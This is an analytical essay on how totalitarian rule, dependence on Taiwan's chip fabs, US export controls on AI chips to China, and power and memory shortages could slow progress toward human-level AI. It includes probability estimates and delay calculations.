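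In all these cases, rival countries limited the damage. They gave the Soviet armed forces a reason to defend cybernetics, and they took in the scientists whom Germany expelled. A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would have no rivals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that only such a government could halt progress in genetics, nanotechnology and AI together. He considered such a government unlikely, because he thought electronic communication spreads knowledge beyond any government's control. He credited fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with defeating the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991. He also expected that a ban would drive research underground.

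Kurzweil's "only" is too strong for anything short of a permanent halt. He complained that campaigners had delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years, and they did so without a dictatorship. His point about underground research also applies less to AI than to genetics, because the largest AI systems require data centres that are hard to hide.

To assess whether a world state of this kind could last, Caplan first looks at why earlier totalitarian states ended. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and he sees no sign that Hitler faced serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The Soviet Union and China changed through succession. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control. Caplan rejects the idea that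 these systems collapsed because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

He argues that new leaders so often relaxed the system mainly because they could see richer and happier neighbouring countries, and senior officials, who travelled most, saw them best. A regime could keep its future leaders from seeing these countries by closing its borders, as North Korea did. But it would then lose access to foreign ideas, and its economy and army would fall behind until other countries could remove it at little risk.

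A world state would not face that choice. Its officials would have no better-run country to admire, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help it survive, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. This part of his argument bears most directly on AI, because a ruler who cannot predict whom a new technology will strengthen has a reason to forbid it. Without foreign competitors, the ban would do the ruler little harm. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them could be nearly as stable, though each would still have to keep up with the others.

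Caplan expects some technologies to help such a regime. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify hidden sceptics inside the party, whom he sees as the danger to the regime, and drugs that extended a dictator's life would postpone the problem of succession. He is less worried about better surveillance, because the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He also fears that alarm about global dangers will lead countries to unite under one government. The surveillance needed to enforce a halt to AI raises the same fear.

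He puts the chance at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also gives the probability under several conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
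| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and they are hard to reconcile. If a single country would bring a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the world can have at most a 20% chance of becoming a single country. Yet he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the overall risk should be above 12.5%, unless he expects most world governments to leave their member countries independent in some sense. The large gap between his 0.1% and 25% estimates remains, so almost all the risk he describes still depends on political unification, which the world has barely begun.

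80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century lower, at under 1% by a rough calculation. It gives a would-be permanent dictator a 5% chance of success if he tries and the technology allows it. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar events, since no state has come close to ruling the world.

### How repression should change a forecast

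Suppose a single repressive country contributes a third of the world's progress in AI, and repression halves its contribution from 2028 onward. World progress then runs at five sixths of its normal pace. If human-level AI would otherwise have arrived in 2034, the slowdown formula gives a delay of 6 × (6/5 − 1) = 1.2 years. Emigration would reduce the delay, because some of the lost researchers would continue their work elsewhere. The delay to the first human-level AI would be close to zero if the country had only been copying the leaders, and longer than 1.2 years if it was well ahead of its rivals.

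A world state could delay AI for far longer, but one is too unlikely in the next few decades to matter much. If Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over a thousand years, the risk is about 0.05% per decade, or 0.1% by 2045. Even if a world state ended AI research permanently, that risk would lower the Astral Codex Ten forecast of a 75% chance of AGI by 2045 only to 74.9%. The risk in these decades may be lower still, because Caplan expects unification to take centuries. But his estimate leaves out world states that would last less than a thousand years, and even a fifty-year one could prevent AI from arriving by a forecaster's deadline. The risk by 2045 would have to be about 5%, roughly fifty times what his estimate implies, to lower the 75% forecast by four percentage points. The risk deserves more weight in forecasts that extend over centuries.

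Much of this small risk may also arise only after human-level AI is developed. 80,000 Hours thinks that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism involve advanced AI. AI could give one state a decisive military advantage and help it monitor the population for signs of resistance. It might also keep carrying out a dictator's instructions after his death, which would solve the succession problem that ended earlier regimes. If human-level AI makes a world state possible, that state cannot have delayed it, so a forecaster who subtracts the whole risk from the chance of human-level AI subtracts too much.

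The exception is AI that falls short of human level but is still powerful enough for conquest and control. A ruler who took over the world with such systems might forbid better ones, for fear that they would disobey or help an opponent. Or he might keep developing AI to secure his succession. Caplan doubts that anyone could get that far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country subjugate the rest, but Caplan thinks modern communications would end that country's monopoly on the technology too soon. The faster AI advances, the less time a would-be ruler has to use systems strong enough for world conquest before somebody builds human-level AI.

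## Dependence on a few chip factories, above all in Taiwan

One Dutch company sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company uses them to make almost all advanced AI chips outside China. Trouble at either company would slow AI developers everywhere at the same time. Research is much less vulnerable to disruption in one country, because people elsewhere can continue work that one government suppresses.

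### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories, or fabs. It sends each design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project part of the circuit onto it, etch the pattern and add new material. They repeat this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes three months or more. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means a newer process that fits more transistors on a chip.

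The newest generations of chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and ordinary lenses absorb. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon and Canon still sell older kinds of lithography machine but gave up on EUV. Inside each EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct it through a vacuum onto the wafer. ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so a country that wanted many new fabs at once would have to wait for them.

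An AI chip then needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory through very fine wiring. Most AI chips use a method called CoWoS, developed by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, TSMC has raised its monthly targets to 125,000 wafers for CoWoS and 165,000 for its 3nm process. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) still describes the supply of advanced processes for AI chips as constrained.

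TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, Focus Taiwan reported earlier. IDC expects 44% for 2026, but it counts a broader market that includes companies making their own chips. Neither figure is for AI chips alone, where TSMC's share is higher. The trade site SemiWiki writes that TSMC's 3nm process has no competition among foundries that take outside orders.

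Other companies also have the technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first. But a designer can't send the same files to another foundry, because each process has its own design rules. Adapting a large chip to a new process can take a year or more.

### The new fabs in the United States and Japan

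TSMC bought land in Arizona in 2020. It began the fifth phase of construction there in December 2026 and has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*. Most of the planned factories do not exist yet. In July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that the first fab was increasing its output while the fourth was still at site preparation. The second fab is due to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*. The third will contribute from 2028 at the earliest, according to 周, in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

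TSMC's first fab in Japan, at Kumamoto, has been producing since the end of 2024 (The Tribune, *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*), but it makes older kinds of chip. The second will make 15,000 wafers a month at 3nm, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026).

| TSMC fab | Process | State in late 2026 | Mass production |
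|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3nm | Built, installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2nm and newer | Machines due from September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Kumamoto, first | Older generations | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3nm | Under construction | 2028 |

Other companies are also building chip factories. Intel makes its newest chips in Arizona, Samsung has a fab in Texas, and Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state backing, aims for 2nm production in 2027. TSMC has filed plans for a $22.6 billion plant in Texas but has not committed to it, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看*.

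However, TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where 周 counts thirteen of its plants due to open over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. One of them is another 3nm fab in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Kumamoto's 15,000 wafers a month would be only 9% of TSMC's current target for 3nm. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which relies on a Taiwanese newspaper, forecasts that fabs outside Taiwan will have about 20% of TSMC's capacity by 2028. By 2030, the United States might have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below.

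AI depends slightly less on Taiwan than these shares suggest, because AI chips often use a process one generation behind the newest. TSMC's Arizona site already makes chips for Nvidia. Packaging is the harder problem, because in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. American-made chips that have to go to Taiwan for packaging would be unusable during a blockade.

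### Gwern's case for regulating fabs

*Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay, since revised, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer, by regulating chip factories. Brain emulation would probably need more computing power than an AI built on efficient methods, so slower hardware would delay it more. Today's AI developers also depend heavily on computing power, so the argument now applies to them too.

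Gwern noted that a new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and that by 2012 TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one. Twenty companies could manufacture at 130nm but only five at 22nm or 20nm. He thought this concentration would survive regulation meant to slow progress, because a large fab gains experience with every wafer and makes each chip more cheaply than several small ones could. If regulation did push production into small plants, it would still slow progress by making chips more expensive. A fab would be hard to run in secret because it needs an enormous building, tens of megawatts of power and a large skilled workforce.

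Gwern used hard drives to show how long a disruption can last. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. The price of storage, which had been halving every year, doubled, and Gwern put the setback at two years. An early reader objected that research had continued during the floods, so prices should return to the old trend once the factories reopened, but they didn't. Gwern extended the old rate of improvement from the higher price and predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes in August 2014, but it bought only 33.

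The floods probably explain only part of that. Dozens of hard-drive makers had merged into three, which weakened competition, and consumers were switching to tablets. A fire at a Japanese chemical plant in July 1993 suggests a more modest effect. The plant made most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips, and spot prices for memory more than doubled within four weeks. An industry analyst quoted by Gwern said chipmakers identified substitutes within a week. The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, but the analyst attributed its length to other causes.

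One reader objected that customers would pay ten times as much for chips if they had to, so higher costs would not stop the industry. Gwern replied that a tenfold increase would be catastrophic for data centres, and noted that Intel's most expensive processor sold for only about $1,000. The reader has turned out to be right. Nvidia's AI processors sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and TSMC kept 66.4% of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A tax on fabs would therefore do little to slow AI unless it was enormous, while a limit on the number of chips would slow it much more.

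TSMC has come close to a monopoly in AI chips, and it still plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. Its customers want better chips every year, and Intel and Samsung would take some of its orders if it stopped improving. Another reader expected the rising cost of fabs to produce a monopoly with little reason to improve its technology.

The political objection is harder to answer. One reader doubted that countries would agree to limit their chip industries, since their competitors would gain. Vinge had made the same argument about a ban on AI. Gwern replied that people had once made the same prediction about nuclear weapons, yet far fewer countries built them than experts had expected. The reader pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty served the interests of the five existing nuclear powers by letting them keep their weapons. Limits on chips would instead require the leading producers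 to restrain themselves.

That makes a worldwide limit unlikely without much greater fear of AI. Limiting one country is easier, because the Dutch government can refuse an export licence for an EUV machine on its own, and the United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China. For their own industries, governments have mostly done the opposite of what Gwern described. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans to build more fabs.

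### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war could therefore limit the supply of chips even if no government had chosen to limit it.

A blockade of Taiwan would stop finished chips from leaving the island and fuel, chemicals and spare parts from entering. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates almost half its electricity. Chip production would probably fall within weeks, although data centres elsewhere would go on installing chips that had already left Taiwan. If the blockade ended after a few months with the factories intact, production could resume fairly quickly. Power could also be a constraint in peacetime. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is concerned about whether the supply will keep up with the company's expansion.

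An invasion would probably stop production for much longer, no matter who controlled the fabs afterwards. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could run the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML, for example, would presumably stop servicing the machines it supplied.

TSMC's fabs in Arizona suggest how long it would take to replace lost capacity in Taiwan. The first took about four years from buying the land to mass production. Hartware reports that TSMC has since cut construction time for fabs abroad to four or five quarters. Machines began arriving at the second Arizona fab in late 2026, for production in the third quarter of 2027, so installation adds most of another year. A new fab could therefore take a little over two years, but that assumes peace and experienced engineers sent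 from Taiwan. Matching TSMC's target for 3nm wafers would also take eleven fabs the size of the second Kumamoto plant. Samsung and Intel could expand too, but they would need the same EUV machines. It seems reasonable to guess that supply would take four years to start growing strongly again.

The economic damage would extend far beyond AI. In 2022 Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. AI companies would lose many of their customers and investors at the same time as their chip supply, though the delay from lost funding would largely overlap with the delay from lost chips.

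### How long the delay would be

Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a threefold gain. Both rates are close to estimates that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published in 2024. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If compute stops growing but methods keep improving, progress continues at

log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41

of its former pace. Human-level AI that was three years away is now 3 × log 15 / log 3 ≈ 7.4 years away, a delay of 4.4 years.

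This calculation assumes the halt is permanent. If compute starts growing fivefold a year again after four years, arrival is 5.4 years away instead, and a six-month halt delays it by less than four months. The supply of new chips also wouldn't fall to zero. But if fabs outside Taiwan could supply a fifth of the output from the year before the halt, they would add only 16% of the original stock each year, compared with the 400% that fivefold growth would have added in the first year alone.

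Developers could also move chips from serving customers to research. Research compute normally doubles about every five months, so each doubling by reassignment would make up for about five months of lost growth, but developers could do this only a few times before they ran out of chips to move. They might not want to do it at all, because with no new chips on the market, customers would bid up the price of using existing ones, and developers would give up more revenue for each chip they used for research.

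The most doubtful assumption is that methods would keep improving as fast as before, since researchers need chips to test them. If a fixed stock of chips slowed this improvement from threefold to twofold a year, human-level AI would be almost twelve years away.

War might instead speed up work on methods, because governments would spend more on AI. In the 1980s, fear of Japanese competition led DARPA to fund AI again, and a military conflict would be a much stronger motive. Extra money could not produce chips until fabs were built, but it could speed up their construction, pay for more researchers and buy computing time from less urgent users. But military secrecy would stop laboratories from learning from each other's results, and armed forces might prefer narrow systems for weapons and intelligence.

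The table changes one assumption at a time, always starting from AI that would arrive in three years without a disruption.

| Assumption | Years until arrival |
|---|---|
| Compute never grows again, methods improve threefold a year | 7.4 |
| Compute growth resumes after four years | 5.4 |
| Fabs outside Taiwan supply a fifth of previous output | 6.7 |
| 5% of chips fail each year without replacement | 7.8 |
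| Developers double the chips used for research | 6.8 |
| Methods improve only twofold a year | 11.7 |
| State spending raises the gain from methods to fourfold a year | 5.9 |

The range from 5.4 to 11.7 years depends largely on methods and the speed of rebuilding. Chip failures and the surviving fabs matter less than one might expect.

As companies build more fabs outside Taiwan, the delay from losing the island's fabs should shrink, though under TSMC's present plans most of its newest capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2030. Some analysts think dependence on Taiwan's fabs also protects the island, because China and the United States both have so much to lose from a war. They call this the "silicon shield". If they are right, new fabs abroad would reduce the damage from a war but make one somewhat more likely.

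The likelihood of a war is very uncertain. In a survey published in 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 65% of the strategists and forecasters who answered agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who agreed, not the probability of an attempt. If everyone thought the chance was 55%, all of them might have agreed.

A forecaster who instead assumes a 2% chance each year of a conflict that halts compute growth for four years should adjust their forecast only slightly. If human-level AI is otherwise three years away, the mean arrival date becomes just over a month later, because the conflict probably won't happen before then. If AI is ten years away, the mean becomes about five months later. Someone who did take the survey's 65% as the probability over ten years would add nearly a year and a half to the mean.

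## Export controls on AI chips to China since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, without limiting purchases by its own companies. This is the closest thing so far to an experiment in slowing AI by limiting hardware. China has received about a tenth of the AI compute installed worldwide since then, yet on most tests its best models trail the best American ones by four to eight months.

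### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to get a licence before sending China any chip above a certain level of performance. The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast data links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 processors and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the rules mainly on arithmetic performance, one of several changes that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes as closing loopholes. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, because BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them.

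In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. Friedman and O'Casey report that BIS also added 140 organisations to the list of those that American companies need a licence to supply (*U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing requirements to most of the world. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. Close allies were exempt, a middle group could expect approval, and China could expect refusal. One purpose was to keep Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US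 announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to fit within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale by requiring a licence, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy some better chips, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recounts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licences possible for the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The exporter must certify, among other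 things, that American buyers have enough of the chip and that production for China won't use foundry capacity needed to supply those buyers.

Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had told cloud companies that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because no goods or software reach the customer (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). On 16 November 2026 it reversed this policy. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain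 a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The same rule formally cancels the diffusion rule and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American.

The limit still allows useful work. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, using Epoch AI's figure for its compute. A run as large as Epoch AI's tentative figure for GPT-5 would take seven years. A company could rent from several data centres, but the limit covers their combined capacity if they share the work. It is too early to know how well BIS can enforce this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests BIS doubted it already had that power.

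### The gap in compute and in ability

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China. At the end of 2025, China had as much computing power as about two million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its largest known data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee.

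Chinese developers confirm they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company but money never had been. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Developers who want more chips or state support have a reason to stress the shortage, but the estimates of compute back up their claims.

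The gap in ability between US and Chinese models is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In a separate comparison, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

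That four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright lengthens the lag to six months. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

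Government testers get similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models four to seven months older on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests general ability. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

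Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the US lead gone after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In tests by the evaluator Arena, the model beat the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber tasks. The Arena result covers only one skill, so it is weak evidence that the overall gap has closed.

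### Why a tenfold shortage costs only months

Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rules. These stocks matter less each year because the leading developers keep buying newer chips in much larger numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

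Chinese companies also gained access to AI chips by renting and buying them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services and had itself built much of Malaysia's new data-centre capacity. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS stated that such sales need a licence, and it told Quartz (2026) that they had needed one since 2023.

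Scarcity also gave developers a reason to use each chip more efficiently. DeepSeek found a way to compress what a model stores about the text it has already read, which reduces the memory needed to serve each user. It also simplified training by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question, instead of training a second model to predict the scores. But DeepSeek published both methods, so American companies can use them too. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute innovate faster overall, because rivals with more compute use most of it for experiments, and OpenAI and Google produced many of the largest advances.

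Copying helps the follower more than the leader. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. One model with 32 billion parameters, trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the method has limits. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

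Even a large shortage of compute amounts to a short delay when the leaders are moving fast. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as in the Taiwan example, the leaders had a tenth of their present effective compute

log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years

ago, or about ten months. If distillation and copying recover a factor of three, the lag falls to about five months, close to what the testers measure. The small gap is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of chips. If frontier growth slowed to threefold a year and stayed there, the same tenfold shortage would eventually correspond to a lag of more than two years before any copying.

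### What China might have had without the controls

We can't tell how much of today's compute gap between American and Chinese AI developers the controls caused from its size alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rules, and American companies then greatly increased their spending. OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Chinese developers might have fallen behind in compute even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

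If Chinese developers could have afforded a third of the leaders' compute without controls, instead of a tenth, the controls would account for about five months of delay at the same growth rate. If they could have afforded only a fifth, the delay would be about three months. These are guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Nobody has observed full enforcement either, because of chip smuggling and renting.

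The shortage may also have changed what Chinese companies try to build. DW (2026) reports that they responded to the chip curbs by concentrating on open models using "good enough" technology. A company that aims for a cheap, widely used model will score lower on tests of frontier capability than a company with the same chips that aims for the most capable model, and the difference looks like an effect of the controls.

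### Effects on the date of human-level AI

Slowing Chinese developers through export controls delays the first human-level AI only if they would otherwise have built it first. Suppose that without the controls they had a 10% chance of doing so, on average six months before the Americans. Removing that chance entirely would make the mean date about 18 days later (10% of six months).

The controls may also speed up the leaders by nearly as much. TSMC's capacity is limited, so an order China can't place leaves room for an American one, which is why BIS added its condition about foundry capacity to the H200 licences. If the controls cut China's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 10%, and all other countries gained in proportion to their own shares, the American share would have risen from 64% to 72%. The extra chips are worth about sixteen days of progress.

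A forecast for when a Chinese developer will reach human-level AI should move more, by at least several months. Chinese developers could fall further behind if AI systems begin to do much of the research, because the companies with the best models and the most chips would gain the most. American companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves, which would make those models harder to distill.

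The present gap between Chinese and American developers is a poor guide to how much limits on hardware could slow AI. Chinese developers copied published advances, trained on the answers of American models and rented American chips, all of which required somebody else to have the compute. If every developer were limited at once, they could still use stockpiles, hidden chips and better methods, but they would have no unrestricted leader to learn from. The resulting delay could be much longer than the present gap.

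The controls may eventually increase the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. A ban gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, and their money and feedback help it improve. So far, the restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines have held Huawei back more than the extra customers have helped it. Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output will fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028. A strong Chinese chip industry therefore matters little if human-level AI arrives by 2030, but it could bring forward a later arrival, especially if a war stopped chip production in Taiwan.

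## Electricity, memory chips and slower growth of computing power

Computing power could also grow more slowly because the industry can't build fast enough, even without a war, a crash or an export ban. An AI processor needs memory, packaging, a building and electricity to work, and whichever is scarcest limits how many processors can run. This slowdown would be gradual and would affect every developer. It is also much more likely than a blockade of Taiwan, so it could matter more to a forecast even if its effect were modest.

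### Power, memory and packaging

An H100 processor draws 700 watts. Epoch AI put the peak demand at 1,700 watts including cooling and the equipment around it, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs 170 megawatts, about as much as 145,000 American households use on average. By July 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

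Before a data centre can connect to the grid, the local utility has to check whether its lines can carry the load, and it may need to build new ones. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists large power connections, completed connection studies and permits among the scarce resources. Anthropic partly avoided the wait by leasing space at five sites from several developers, who could all build at once. Together the sites will have 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. A company can also pay for new gas or solar power, but Epoch AI expected that to take three to five years from the decision. Governments can also refuse permits.

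High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. To produce each word, a language model's processors have to read billions of parameters from memory, so a faster processor helps little unless its memory is faster too. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and they need years to build new factories. Suppliers expect the shortage to last until 2030. They benefit if customers believe this and sign long contracts, but they also have reason to expand cautiously because they lost a great deal of money in past gluts.

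In 2024 Epoch AI named memory and advanced packaging as the two limits on the supply of AI chips. TSMC has since raised its packaging targets, but demand has grown as well. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a processor rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, as one would expect if supply, not demand, was the limit.

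### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI analyzed how large a single training run could be by 2030 if someone were willing to pay for it. For comparison, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
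| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for each step of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because each step of training has to finish before the next can begin. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps very little. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible, and that power would probably run short first.

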